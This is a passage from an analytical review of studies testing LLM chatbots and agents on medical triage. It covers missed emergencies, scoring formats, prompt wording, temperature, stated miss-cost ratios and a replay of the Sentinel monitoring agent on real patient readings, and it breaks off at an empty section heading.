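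Their first study used 17 new scenarios, which LLMs wrote under a physician's direction. Five models scored 63.6% with the exam-style prompt and 70.1% with messages like those a patient might write. The difference was largest in an asthma case, which the team ran 25 times per model in each format. When the models had to choose a lettered answer, GPT-5.2 picked the emergency department 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. All three recommended it every time when they could answer in their own words. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

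That looked like a strong case against forcing a letter, but the scenarios weren't the original ones, and the diabetic patient was much more obviously ill. The second study therefore used the Mount Sinai team's own 60 vignettes, each in its standard variant, with six models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An LLM rewrote each vignette in a patient's voice without adding or removing facts, and a physician checked the rewrites. Two wordings and two kinds of answer make four formats:

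| Wording of the case | Kind of answer | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, in the original template | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's voice | One letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient's voice | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |

This time, models did worse when they answered in free text. Given the same message in a patient's voice, they had an under-triage rate of 50%, compared with 21% when they had to choose a lettered option.

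The reason is mostly the scoring. Two LLM judges converted each written reply into a letter, and every "miss" behind the 50% was a C, which means "within 24 to 48 hours". For the diabetic patient without lab results, the replies said this looked like ketoacidosis and told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The scale has no level for "today", and the judges had to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions, so they scored same-day advice as a C.

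Even the judges found this hard to apply. Six models wrote free-text replies to the original wording of that case, and one judge scored one reply as an emergency referral while the other scored five.

About 60% of the written replies also made the next step depend on something the model didn't know, and 37% asked the patient a question. A test with a single message scores the first reply as if it were the final decision.

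### What survives of each claim

The 52% figure is an average of the results for just two patients, 88% and 16%. It is not a reliable estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, or of how often chatbots in general do.

The evidence of failure is stronger for the asthma case. ChatGPT Health picked C itself, from a list that defined C as seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, so no judge had to convert a written reply into a letter. The prompt can't fully explain the failure, because on the standard variant with test results, all six other models chose D from the identical prompt in both runs, while ChatGPT Health chose C. Across all 16 variants of the case, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 13 times.

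The asthma case without test results is much less clear. None of the six models reliably chose D for it in any format. A physician on Fraile Navarro and colleagues' team, who reviewed a sample of the replies without seeing the judges' scores, didn't think D was the only defensible level for a patient who could still speak in full sentences. This is one co-author's opinion, and three physicians who cited guidelines disagreed, but those three had also co-written the study they were marking.

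Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed convincingly that format changes the measured rate, but they did not show that the underlying failures are artifacts of format. In an earlier version of their paper, they blamed format and "not model capability", but they have since changed the title to "not only". They also point out that the model writes a new reply for each format, so the advice itself may have changed along with the scoring.

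One of their own results also suggests that such failures aren't limited to ChatGPT Health. In the first study, they ran the original prompts for the two emergencies without test results in all 16 variants. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department every time, but Claude Opus did so in only 7 of 16 responses for asthma and 9 of 16 for ketoacidosis, so it missed half of them. The second study used only the standard variant, so its 17% may be too low for prompts that include a friend's reassurance.

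OpenAI's reply to the Mount Sinai study was similar to the Australian team's argument. According to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026), a spokesperson said the product is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The spokesperson also said only a limited number of people had access and the company was still improving the product's safety before a wider release. OpenAI told Pulse, a British magazine for family doctors, that it updates the model continuously.

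This objection to the design is fair, but it isn't evidence that the system does better in conversation. A good follow-up question might have corrected the mistake about the asthma patient, but if the system had asked "Can you speak in full sentences?", the answer would have reinforced it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test in which researchers write the patient's answers in advance and let the model ask the questions. They call this the most important experiment missing from the field, including from their own work.

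### Fifteen chatbots and 28 psychiatric emergencies

Later studies used more emergencies and newer models. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots, mostly in March 2026, on 112 psychiatric vignettes, 28 of them emergencies. GPT-5.4 drafted the cases and a psychiatrist screened them. Claude Opus 4.6 then rewrote each case as a message from the patient or a relative. The messages had a median length of 564 words and included all the facts needed for the decision.

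The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%), each time answering "within 24 to 48 hours". The published 95% interval is 1.8% to 15.9%. That is about three times as wide as it would be if the trials had been independent (roughly 3.7% to 8.2%), because all 15 chatbots judged the same 28 cases.

Of the chatbots' 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent, and chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. GPT-5.4 missed none of the 28 emergencies but got only 43% of all cases right, while Gemini 3.1 Pro missed one and got about 68% right. With 28 emergencies, a perfect score is compatible with a miss rate of up to 10%, so there is little reason to call GPT-5.4 safer than Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4's lower accuracy is good reason to think it would send many more people to hospital unnecessarily.

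The reference standard was less reliable than in the ChatGPT Health test. Fifty clinicians rated the cases independently, with five to eight rating each case, and two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63% of the time. Among cases that at least three-quarters of raters called emergencies, the miss rate was 8.1%.

Free text didn't raise the miss rate here. When Weilnhammer and colleagues removed the four levels from the prompt and asked for one sentence of advice, the chatbots recognized 96% of emergencies, compared with 94% before. The scoring rule may explain part of the difference from the Australian result. Weilnhammer's team used an LLM judge that scored the most urgent action in the reply, while the Australian team's judges scored the main recommendation. A reply such as "see a doctor today, and go to the emergency department if your ketones are high" could count as catching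 the emergency under the first rule and missing it under the second.

The UK AI Security Institute funded the study, and Microsoft paid for the clinicians' ratings. Two authors work for Microsoft, which sells its own health chatbot.

### Breathing problems and urology

In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of same-day advice by using a scale with a separate level for it. In July 2026, they asked three consumer chatbots 150 questions about breathing and lung disease, including 50 that described emergencies. Respiratory physicians graded the replies without knowing which chatbot had written them.

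| Model | Emergencies under-triaged | 95% interval | Severely under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4 of 50 (8%) | 2% to 19% | 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8 of 50 (16%) | 7% to 29% | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 | 11 of 50 (22%) | 12% to 36% | 5 |

"Severely" means the reply recommended something slower than same-day care. By that stricter measure, the miss rates were 2%, 6% and 10%. So most of the misses were replies that recommended same-day care to patients who should have gone straight to an emergency department.

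The published counts don't account for every answer. ChatGPT-5.5 had 42 acceptable answers and 4 under-triaged ones, which leaves 4 of the 50 unexplained. These can't be over-triage, because the questions already called for the most urgent level. Missing recommendations could explain at most two of them, because only two of the model's replies in the whole first round gave none. The other two models have similar gaps, so the true miss rates could be somewhat higher than the published ones.

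*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models of any study in this section. On August 15, 2026, the team, led from the Chinese PLA General Hospital in Beijing, gave six systems 50 vignettes in Chinese, half of them emergencies, three times each. DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.8-MAX, GPT-5.6 Sol and the health assistant Ant Afu caught all 25 emergencies in every run. Kimi 3.0 missed one emergency in one run. Claude Opus 4.8 missed the emergency in 5 of its 75 responses to emergency vignettes, involving three patients.

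These results are much better than ChatGPT Health's, but no misses in 25 emergencies is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 11%. The emergencies also came from only ten conditions, several of which, such as a twisted testicle, are hard to mistake for anything mild. Cai and colleagues point out that a program that always answered "emergency department" would also have scored 100% on the emergencies.

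A reply could get the urgency right and still include unsafe advice. For a man whose foreskin was trapped and cutting off blood flow, Kimi and DeepSeek correctly recommended the emergency department. But they then gave him detailed instructions for treating it himself, which both urologists grading the replies considered unsafe.

OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since August, so none of these percentages describes their current systems. The percentages also don't form a trend, because each study used different patients, scales and scoring rules.

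### Emergencies without the classic sign

In their explanations for the missed cases, the chatbots tended to cite danger signs the patient didn't have. ChatGPT Health noted that the asthma patient could still speak in full sentences. In the psychiatric study, chatbots often identified severe deterioration but chose a lower urgency level on the grounds that the person wasn't actively suicidal or violent.

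Claude Opus 4.8 made a similar argument in the urology test. A 58-year-old man with diabetes had a low fever, with numbness and swelling between his genitals and anus. These can be early signs of Fournier gangrene, a fast-spreading infection that destroys tissue. The model attributed the numbness partly to diabetic nerve damage and suggested a routine clinic visit "today or tomorrow". It advised emergency care only if the fever passed 38.5 °C, the swelling spread or substantial pain developed.

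In each case, the model treated the absence of a late or dramatic sign as reassurance. A model's stated reasons aren't always what drove its answer, and researchers picked these examples because they were striking. But the counts also fit this pattern. ChatGPT Health missed none of the four textbook emergencies, but it missed the emergency in most of its responses about an asthma attack that was still getting worse. A headache six days after birth is more like the asthma attack, since the patient may otherwise feel fairly well.

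The models' stated confidence doesn't help to find these cases. All 23 psychiatric misses came with a "high" confidence rating, so a clinic that asked nurses to review only low-confidence answers would have caught none of them. ChatGPT Health's stated confidence averaged 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for vignette difficulty.

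### Do errors gather at the extremes?

The Mount Sinai team described an "inverted U", with the best accuracy at the middle levels of urgency and the worst at either end. They suggested that training data contain relatively few extreme cases. Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, who wasn't involved in the study, turned this into a general statement that LLMs are "least safe at the clinical extremes". The psychiatric study found nearly the opposite:

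| Level of urgency | ChatGPT Health, correct | 15 chatbots, psychiatry, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 35% | 46% |
| Second | 93% | 20% |
| Third | 77% | 52% |
| Emergency | 48% | 94% |

The second levels differ slightly, since one means a doctor's visit in the next few weeks and the other means an assessment within a week. This difference can't explain a gap this large.

The inverted U depends heavily on the choice of scenarios. Its emergency end includes only the asthma and diabetes patients. Adding the four textbook emergencies raises accuracy there from 48% to 83%, which is higher than at the next level down, so accuracy no longer drops at that end. At the other end, ChatGPT Health triaged 66% of home-care cases correctly when it had test results and 5% when it didn't. Sending someone to a doctor may be reasonable when their message has no measurements, especially if the system can't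 ask for any.

Other studies differ on how performance changes with urgency. In urology, the models did best on emergencies and often confused home care with a routine visit. On the respiratory questions, the share of acceptable replies fell as risk rose, but replies also had to include more to be rated acceptable when there were warning signs to mention.

*Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested models on 300 messages that real patients had written to an online medical service. The best-performing models, all small or older ones, had the most trouble with messages that needed review within 24 to 48 hours, but they also flagged only 42% to 65% of the 26 emergencies. The low detection rate might mean that real messages are harder than vignettes, but the researchers who set the correct answers weren't acting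 as clinicians, so some of the disagreement may come from their mistakes. Sentinel, which ran on real patient records, had yet another pattern of errors.

The most consistent of these findings is that LLMs over-triage minor complaints. There is no good evidence that they do worst on emergencies as a class.

### From a test case to a rate

A vignette study can't supply a miss rate for a clinic, because the overall rate depends on the mix of cases. ChatGPT Health's miss rate was 88% on the asthma case, 16% on the diabetes case and zero on the other four emergencies. Equal numbers of asthma and diabetes cases give the published overall rate of 52%, while equal numbers of all six emergencies give 17%. If 5% of emergencies resembled the asthma case, 5% resembled the diabetes case and the rest resembled the other four, the rate would be about 5%. To work out which mix applies, a clinic would need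 to know which emergencies its patients write in about and how they describe them.

Vignettes are much better at exposing a particular weakness. When a system under-triages the same patient in 28 of 32 responses, chance is not a plausible explanation, and the developer can rerun that case after every update. A later pass is weaker evidence than the original failure, because the Mount Sinai team published its prompts and correct answers, and newer models may have trained on them. To check whether the weakness is gone, a tester should write new cases of worsening asthma rather than reuse the old one.

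## Experiments that change one thing in a case

ChatGPT Health under-triaged the same asthma patient in 28 of 32 responses. The model may have missed the danger, or it may have identified the danger and still rated the patient as able to wait a day. To tell such explanations apart, researchers keep the patient the same and change one thing, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues did with the format of the answer. Other teams have varied how much of the interview a model reads, how the record describes the patient, how random the output is, and how severe the prompt describes a miss as being.

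### More of the interview, no better answer

A triage nurse usually starts by asking what brought the patient in (the chief complaint), then asks about history and measures vital signs. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs use the information that follows the chief complaint. They used 425 simulated nurse-patient conversations based on emergency department records, spread almost evenly over the five ESI levels, with 172 at level 1 or 2. Each model assigned a level after the first four turns, which cover the chief complaint, and again after a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of the remaining turns.

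The team scored the models with a weighted kappa, which penalizes large errors more than small ones and is 0 when agreement is no better than chance. With complete records, the six models scored between 0.59 and 0.70, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. All six scored lower on the conversations at all five points, and reading more of the interview didn't help. Claude Opus 4.6 and the larger of two Qwen models did worse later in the interview than after four turns. More turns also didn't significantly improve scores on 50 conversations written by emergency clinicians. Extended reasoning and two other prompting methods helped only the two smallest models, and only slightly.

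The team then deleted parts of the interview. Removing the first four turns changed the scores by up to 0.21, and the change persisted through the rest of the interview. Removing later turns made almost no difference.

Srirag and colleagues call this anchoring, a word that usually means giving too much weight to whatever comes first. But when they moved the complaint to the end of the interview, the final scores returned to normal. The models therefore seem to give too much weight to the complaint wherever it appears, and too little to everything else. (Order may matter somewhat as well, since shuffling the turns also changed the scores.)

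The later turns did contain useful evidence. In 50 of the simulated conversations, three clinicians and the six models could commit to a triage level at each point or wait for more information. The clinicians tended to wait longer and scored between 0.89 and 0.94. The best model, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.30, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.28 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.22.

The models could also find the warning signs when asked. From the later turns alone, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 agreed on an average of 3.8 red flags per level 1 patient and 1.8 per level 5 patient. Yet the more of the interview the models read, the less likely they were to choose the correct level. In the four open-weight models, whose probabilities the team could measure, the probability of the correct level typically fell by a factor of two to six from the first point measured to the last.

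The models' answers clustered at levels 2 and 3, so their low weighted kappa scores reflect over-triage of minor complaints as well as under-triage of the sickest patients, and can't be read as miss rates. The clinicians also did far better than nurses do in practice, given the 59% accuracy that the ESI handbook cites. The simulated interviews probably made the right level clearer than real ones do.

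The result is worrying for agents because their supposed advantage over chatbots is that they get more data. An agent could fetch the delivery date and the blood pressure reading of 162/104 for the woman with the headache, include both in its summary, and still assign the triage level for an ordinary headache. A test that checked only whether the agent looked up the right facts would pass it. A better test would run the case with and without the decisive fact and check whether the triage level changes.

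The results also allow a more hopeful interpretation, because the models did much better with records than with conversations, and agents' tools often return data in a form similar to a record. An agent might do better if it listed everything it had found and then made a fresh decision from the list. Srirag and colleagues didn't test agents, so this is only a guess.

Newer models may also make better use of late evidence. *DoC* (2026) trained a system to either name a diagnosis or wait as an emergency medical dialogue unfolded, and compared it with one clinician on 60 dialogues. After 30% of the dialogue, the system was right 70% of the time and the clinician 62%. By the end, the system reached 80% and the clinician 90%. Both improved with the later turns, but the clinician's accuracy rose nearly three times as much. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol, which are newer than the models in the interview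 study, also did better than the clinician early on. These results are for diagnosis, so somebody still needs to repeat the interview experiment on urgency with current models.

### The same patient in different words

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a patient's gender and tone affect the advice they get. They had GPT-4o rewrite medical cases in four ways: switching the patient's gender, removing mentions of gender, making the tone more colorful, and making the tone more uncertain. Before changing gender, they excluded cases in which it might be medically relevant.

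Ten physicians and five LLMs then answered three yes-or-no questions about each version: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed to be seen in person, and whether they needed a test or a referral. The reference standard was the majority vote of three physicians on the original text. No physician saw two versions of the same case.

GPT-4o's accuracy on the original cases was 91.7%, slightly above the physicians' 90.5%. When the tone was colorful, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 16.

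A rewrite can accidentally change the medical facts, though. "My head is exploding" may suggest a different headache from "my head hurts badly". The team therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority answer was the same before and after the rewrite. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| | Manage at home | See in person | Test or referral |
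|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| GPT-4o | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |

The physicians' changes were nearly guaranteed to be close to zero, because the team kept only the cases where their majority answer hadn't changed. This makes the comparison with the models somewhat unfair. But the models' drops are still a problem, because the right answers presumably stayed the same.

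All five models are now old, and the study provides better evidence about over-triage than about missed emergencies. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the rewrites often made this worse. On the question about in-person care, a clinic appointment and an emergency department visit also count as the same answer.

*Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), from UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas, describes an experiment there by Philip Jarrett and colleagues. Using emergency department records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, they paired patients who had seemed about equally ill on arrival. Only one patient in each pair later deteriorated. The researchers asked three open-source LLMs which patient to prioritize, and all three picked the one who later deteriorated much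 more often than chance would predict. The researchers then added a detail to that patient's record and asked again.

*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of added detail. Describing a patient as a heavy user of the emergency department turned the model's choice away from that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and adding a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. The heavy-user description had some harmful effect in every model and at both hospitals. Adding the patient's race, language or insurance status had no consistent harmful effect.

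Those percentages are the worst results across models and hospitals, and adding almost any sentence might change a few close decisions. A fairer measure is the difference between neutral and stigmatizing descriptions of the same kind of history. The stigmatizing version did more harm in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. This difference isn't purely an effect of wording, because one pair compared "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today", and the second patient is probably in more danger. Moving that patient down the queue is a worse mistake than responding to stigmatizing language alone.

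The reference standard in this experiment was what later happened to the patients, so clinicians' prejudices couldn't determine which answers counted as correct. But the models compared only two patients at a time, and they may make different errors when triaging a crowded waiting room.

Agents are more exposed to this problem than chatbots that read only the patient's message, because an agent can open the visit history and find that the patient came in 17 times last year. An agent checking when the patient gave birth may also find an old psychiatric admission, which could lower the patient's priority when the birth should raise it.

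### The same answer every time

A setting called temperature controls how random an LLM's output is, so it partly determines how much the model's answers to the same case vary. At temperature 0, the model almost always picks the most likely next piece of text, so repeated runs are nearly identical.

Harada (2026), in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, tested how lowering the temperature affects safety in gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model. The model read symptom descriptions in Japanese and chose one of ten actions, from resting to calling an ambulance. Harada combined six urgent scenarios with invented patients to make 24 cases and ran each case many times. With one of the two prompts, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised the share of runs that gave the most common answer, averaged over cases, from 0.44 to 0.91. But the model under-triaged urgent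 cases 99.7% to 100% of the time at both settings. For a sudden, severe headache that got worse with movement, its most common answer at temperature 0 was self-care.

That is not a realistic miss rate for a triage tool. The prompts told the model to behave like a layperson and avoid treatment advice, so it may have been predicting what an ordinary person would do. Harada also based the acceptable answers on published Japanese triage guidance, without clinicians reviewing each case. Still, the experiment clearly shows a system becoming much more consistent without becoming any more correct.

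Making a model more consistent can make its triage worse. Suppose a patient needs emergency care, and at its usual temperature a model recommends the emergency department in 40% of runs and a routine appointment in the other 60%. If the developer makes the model always give its most likely answer, it will recommend a routine appointment every time.

Running the model five times and taking a majority vote has a milder version of the same effect. If each run has an 80% chance of being right about a patient, the vote is right 94% of the time. If each run has a 40% chance, the vote is right only 32% of the time, and at 10%, less than 1%. Voting corrects mistakes the model makes occasionally but reinforces those it makes most of the time. Srirag and colleagues also tried a five-run vote, which didn't stop the models from relying too heavily on the chief complaint.

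A clinic that worries mostly about misses could instead act on the most urgent of the five answers. For the patient whose emergency the model catches in 40% of runs, this would catch it 92% of the time. But a harmless case with a 10% chance of a false alarm per run would be referred 41% of the time. And if the model never flags a certain kind of emergency, for instance because it doesn't connect a headache with a recent birth, running it more times won't help.

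Adding a model from another company may not help much either. The six models in the interview study came from four developers, yet they agreed with one another more than with the correct triage levels. A majority vote among them did worse on the later turns of the clinician-written interviews than after the first four. Developers train their models on much of the same text, so the models may well make the same mistakes.

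Reruns are more useful for finding cases that the model answers inconsistently. If its five answers differ, a nurse should see the patient. But if all five answers are that the patient can wait, their agreement is no evidence against a mistake the model makes every time.

### Telling the model how bad a miss is

Yamin and colleagues tried to separate a model's estimate of danger from how much weight it gives to missing an emergency. In one conversation, they asked each model only for the probability that a patient needed emergency care. In a separate conversation, they asked it whether the same patient should go to the emergency department now, yes or no.

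Comparing the answers over many patients shows the probability above which the model answers yes, and this threshold implies how much worse the model treats a miss than an unnecessary visit. A model that answers yes whenever its estimate is above 20% is acting as though a miss were four times as bad. The team then asked the second question again with a ratio stated in the prompt. The seven ratios they used ranged from a miss being 100 times less serious than an unnecessary visit to 100 times more serious. They tested six models, each at three reasoning settings, on variants of the Mount Sinai cases.

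The models' estimates ranked the patients well. Given one emergency and one other case at random, the four models in the main comparison would give the emergency the higher probability 95% to 99% of the time. The emergencies were again only the asthma and diabetes patients. When the team added the textbook emergencies and also counted the cases physicians had been unsure about as emergencies, the figure was 88% to 94%.

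So GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, could usually identify these patients as being at higher risk than others. When told that a miss was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, it correctly referred roughly 50% more of the emergencies, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. The reported wording could mean a relative increase or an increase of 50 percentage points. From ChatGPT Health's 48%, a relative increase would bring detection to about 72% and remove a little under half of the misses, while an increase of 50 points would remove nearly all of them. In the wider analysis, detection rose by roughly 30% from 42%, which would remove about a fifth of the misses if the increase is relative and about half if it is in percentage points. Unnecessary referrals rose slightly in that analysis.

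The missing priority can't be the whole explanation, though. Lowering a threshold normally reduces misses but raises false alarms, so a large drop in misses without more false alarms suggests that the original decisions were also inconsistent. Yamin and colleagues found signs of this. ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probability estimates would have allowed at the same false-alarm rate. The product's hidden instructions may have contributed. The yes-or-no question also differs from the four-letter scale in the original test.

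With no stated ratio, the other models in the main comparison behaved quite differently, catching 94% to 100% of the emergencies and sending 12% to 28% of the remaining cases to the emergency department unnecessarily. Not all models followed the stated ratio closely. GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning barely changed its threshold, while Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved theirs in the right direction but by less than the ratio required. A clinic that writes "a miss is ten times worse" into its instructions should check that the referrals change accordingly.

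A stated ratio also can't correct a bad estimate. Suppose a model reads only the headache message and estimates a 2% probability of danger. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about 9%, and the model won't refer her. If a miss is a hundred times as bad, the model will refer her, but it will also refer many people with ordinary headaches. For this patient, looking up the birth and the blood pressure would help much more than changing the threshold.

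A clinic can use the same two questions to decide how to fix a miss. If the model's estimate was high and it still didn't refer the patient, the referral threshold is probably wrong. If the estimate was low, the model lacked information it needed or misinterpreted what it had.

### Leaving some cases undecided

A triage system can decide only the clear cases and leave the others to a nurse or to further questions, whereas a single threshold forces a decision on every patient. *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026) tested this idea with 16 decision models, which assign a probability to each of a fixed set of triage levels instead of writing a reply. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) measured a median response time of 0.4 seconds for Jev, one such model, at an estimated cost of about two cents per thousand calls.

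On 233 synthetic cases, the best models chose the right triage level 72.1% of the time. On 10,000 real cases, they agreed with an existing triage algorithm 56.1% of the time. They did better when they only had to separate emergencies from everything else. Given a user's demographics, chief complaints, risk factors and answers to questions about red flags, the best model ranked a random emergency above a random non-emergency 87% of the time. With a 5% error margin, it could determine whether the case was an emergency for about half of users.

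Agreement with the algorithm doesn't show that a decision was safe, because the algorithm isn't a record of what happened to those 10,000 people. If the algorithm and the model both missed the same emergency, the case would still count as agreement.

The safety of a 5% margin also depends on which decisions it covers. Suppose a model decides 5,000 cases, of which 100 are emergencies. A margin that covers all decisions allows 250 errors, so the model could miss every emergency and still meet it. If the margin covers only the emergencies, it allows five misses. A clinic would want to set separate limits for missed emergencies and other errors.

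In *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026), withholding the less confident half of decision models' answers raised accuracy on medical text tasks from 76–83% to 96–99%. This is more encouraging than the psychiatric study, where chatbots rated their confidence "high" on every emergency they missed, possibly because a decision model's confidence comes from the probabilities it assigns to the options, while the chatbots had to describe theirs in words. But a model with high accuracy over many tasks could still confidently miss a few emergencies in triage. On emergency acuity levels, the best model was right 56% of the time, compared with 85% for triage nurses.

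Another approach is to check whether the record contains enough evidence for a diagnosis. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) had one LLM rate the evidence in 181 liver cancer cases without seeing another LLM's diagnosis. The system then automatically accepted the diagnoses for the half of cases with the strongest evidence. These diagnoses had a high pass rate, but this depended heavily on the record including radiologists' written conclusions, which are often not yet available in triage.

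Bontrup recommends using decision models to shorten symptom assessments rather than to replace existing triage software. A shorter assessment may leave out the question that would have changed the answer. For example, a 30-year-old woman with a headache and no listed risk factors looks like a clear non-emergency, so the assessment could end before anyone asks whether she recently gave birth. It would be safer to let the model stop early only when it is confident that the patient needs emergency care.

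## Agents run on the records of real patients

A replay runs a triage system on past patient records without affecting anyone's care. Unlike vignettes, these records describe real patients, but they don't come with a correct triage answer. Researchers therefore have to work it out from what happened to the patient later, or ask clinicians to vote. Kaiser Permanente used later events to evaluate its own triage staff, and the developer of Sentinel used votes to evaluate its agent.

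### How often triage staff get it wrong

*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) estimated that staff at 21 Kaiser emergency departments mis-triaged 32.2% of 5.3 million adult visits between 2016 and 2020. This includes the 3.3% of all visits that they under-triaged.

Five emergency physicians and three nurses listed treatments and events that indicate serious illness, and sorted them into tiers. The top tier included going on a ventilator, entering intensive care or dying in the department, all within an hour of arrival. The second tier covered the same events later in the visit, along with certain drugs and breathing support through a mask. A program then searched every record for these treatments and events. If a nurse had assigned ESI level 3 and the patient later had a top-tier or second-tier event, the program counted the visit as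 under-triage. Clinicians who checked 200 random records by hand agreed with the program 96% of the time.

The audit's miss rate of about a third covers patients with an event in either tier and counts both level 1 and level 2 as correct. The audit's definition required level 1 for patients in the top tier, but staff put 46.8% of them at level 2 and 14.1% at level 3 or lower. The miss rate for these sickest patients was therefore 14% if level 2 counts as correct and 61% if only level 1 does.

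Using outcomes as the reference standard avoids grading nurses' decisions by nurses' own opinions. But treatment is an imperfect measure of how much danger a patient was in on arrival. The audit counts a triage error if a patient was stable at the front desk and collapsed two hours later, even if the nurse judged correctly at the time. It wouldn't count a miss if the department sent a patient home with an unrecognized stroke, because she had none of the listed treatments. The true miss rate could therefore be higher or lower than a third.

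Nurses' under-triage rates differed threefold between hospitals, and Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of under-triage than White patients after adjustment for other factors. The nurses used the fourth version of the ESI, which the Emergency Nurses Association has since revised. *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)*, a study protocol, cites overall mis-triage rates of 14.5% to 33% from around the world.

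A follow-up study, *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025), covered three conditions in which delay can be fatal. At the same hospitals over the same five years, it found 915 patients with bleeding around the brain, 480 with a tear in the aorta and 4,534 with a major heart attack. There was about one brain bleed per 5,800 visits and one aortic tear per 11,000. Staff assigned level 3 or a less urgent level to 39% of the bleeds, 30% of the tears and 16% of the heart attacks. Fewer than half of the patients with a bleed had headache among their first two listed complaints.

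Under-triaged patients with a tear waited about 9 minutes longer for a scan order and spent 64 minutes longer in the department. For heart attacks, under-triage made almost no difference to the time before the key test, because these hospitals have a protocol for quickly recording the heart's electrical activity. The median order for that test came in under five minutes at every triage level. This is a good argument for building similar fixed rules around an agent.

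### How the Sentinel test worked

Sentinel sorts readings that patients take at home. AnsibleHealth, the American company that built it, monitors people with heart failure, high blood pressure, lung disease and diabetes. Kim and colleagues tested Sentinel on 500 readings from 340 patients, all taken within 24 hours on a weekday in 2026. AnsibleHealth paid for the study, and all the researchers list the company as an affiliation. The patients' average age was 70 and only ten were under 50, so the results can't support any claim about pregnancy.

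The agent used Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since succeeded, and had 21 tools. It received the raw reading and the patient's identifier, and had to fetch everything else. It looked up diagnoses, medications, earlier visits and past vital signs for every reading, but searched the clinical notes for only about 62% of them. It averaged ten tool calls per reading, rising to 14 for those it rated emergencies. The tools returned only data that existed when the patient took the reading, so the agent couldn't see what happened next.

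Sentinel chose one of four levels: emergency (contact the patient within an hour), urgent (within 24 hours), monitor (review within 14 days) or not an issue. Three physicians and three nurse practitioners used the same scale. Three of the six rated each reading, and their majority vote was the reference standard. The team dropped 33 readings on which all three chose different levels, leaving 467:

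| Majority vote | Readings | Sentinel agreed | Sentinel rated lower | Sentinel rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 24 | 23 (96%) | 1 | – |
| Urgent | 80 | 45 (56%) | 11 or 12 | 23 or 24 |
| Monitor | 121 | 53 (44%) | 25 or 26 | 42 or 43 |
| Not an issue | 242 | 203 (84%) | – | 39 |

(The last two columns follow from the published totals, which leave one reading uncertain.)

The 96% is based on only 24 emergencies, so combining the top two levels gives a more reliable estimate. A majority of reviewers wanted someone to contact the patient within a day for 104 readings. Sentinel rated 12 of these "monitor" or "not an issue", a miss rate of 11.5% (95% interval roughly 6% to 19%). The miss rate rises to 20% if readings are included when only one of three reviewers wanted that contact.

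Sentinel called 56 readings emergencies, and the majority agreed on 23 of them, a precision of 41%. But the majority rated 23 or 24 of the other 33 urgent, so only nine or ten of the alarms were for patients who, in its view, could wait longer than a day. The number of alarms could still be a problem. Sentinel rated 12.6% of all 500 readings as emergencies. At 1,000 readings a day, the volume Kim and colleagues use to estimate costs, staff would have to contact about 126 patients a day, each within an hour.

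### Simple rules, and the same reading five times

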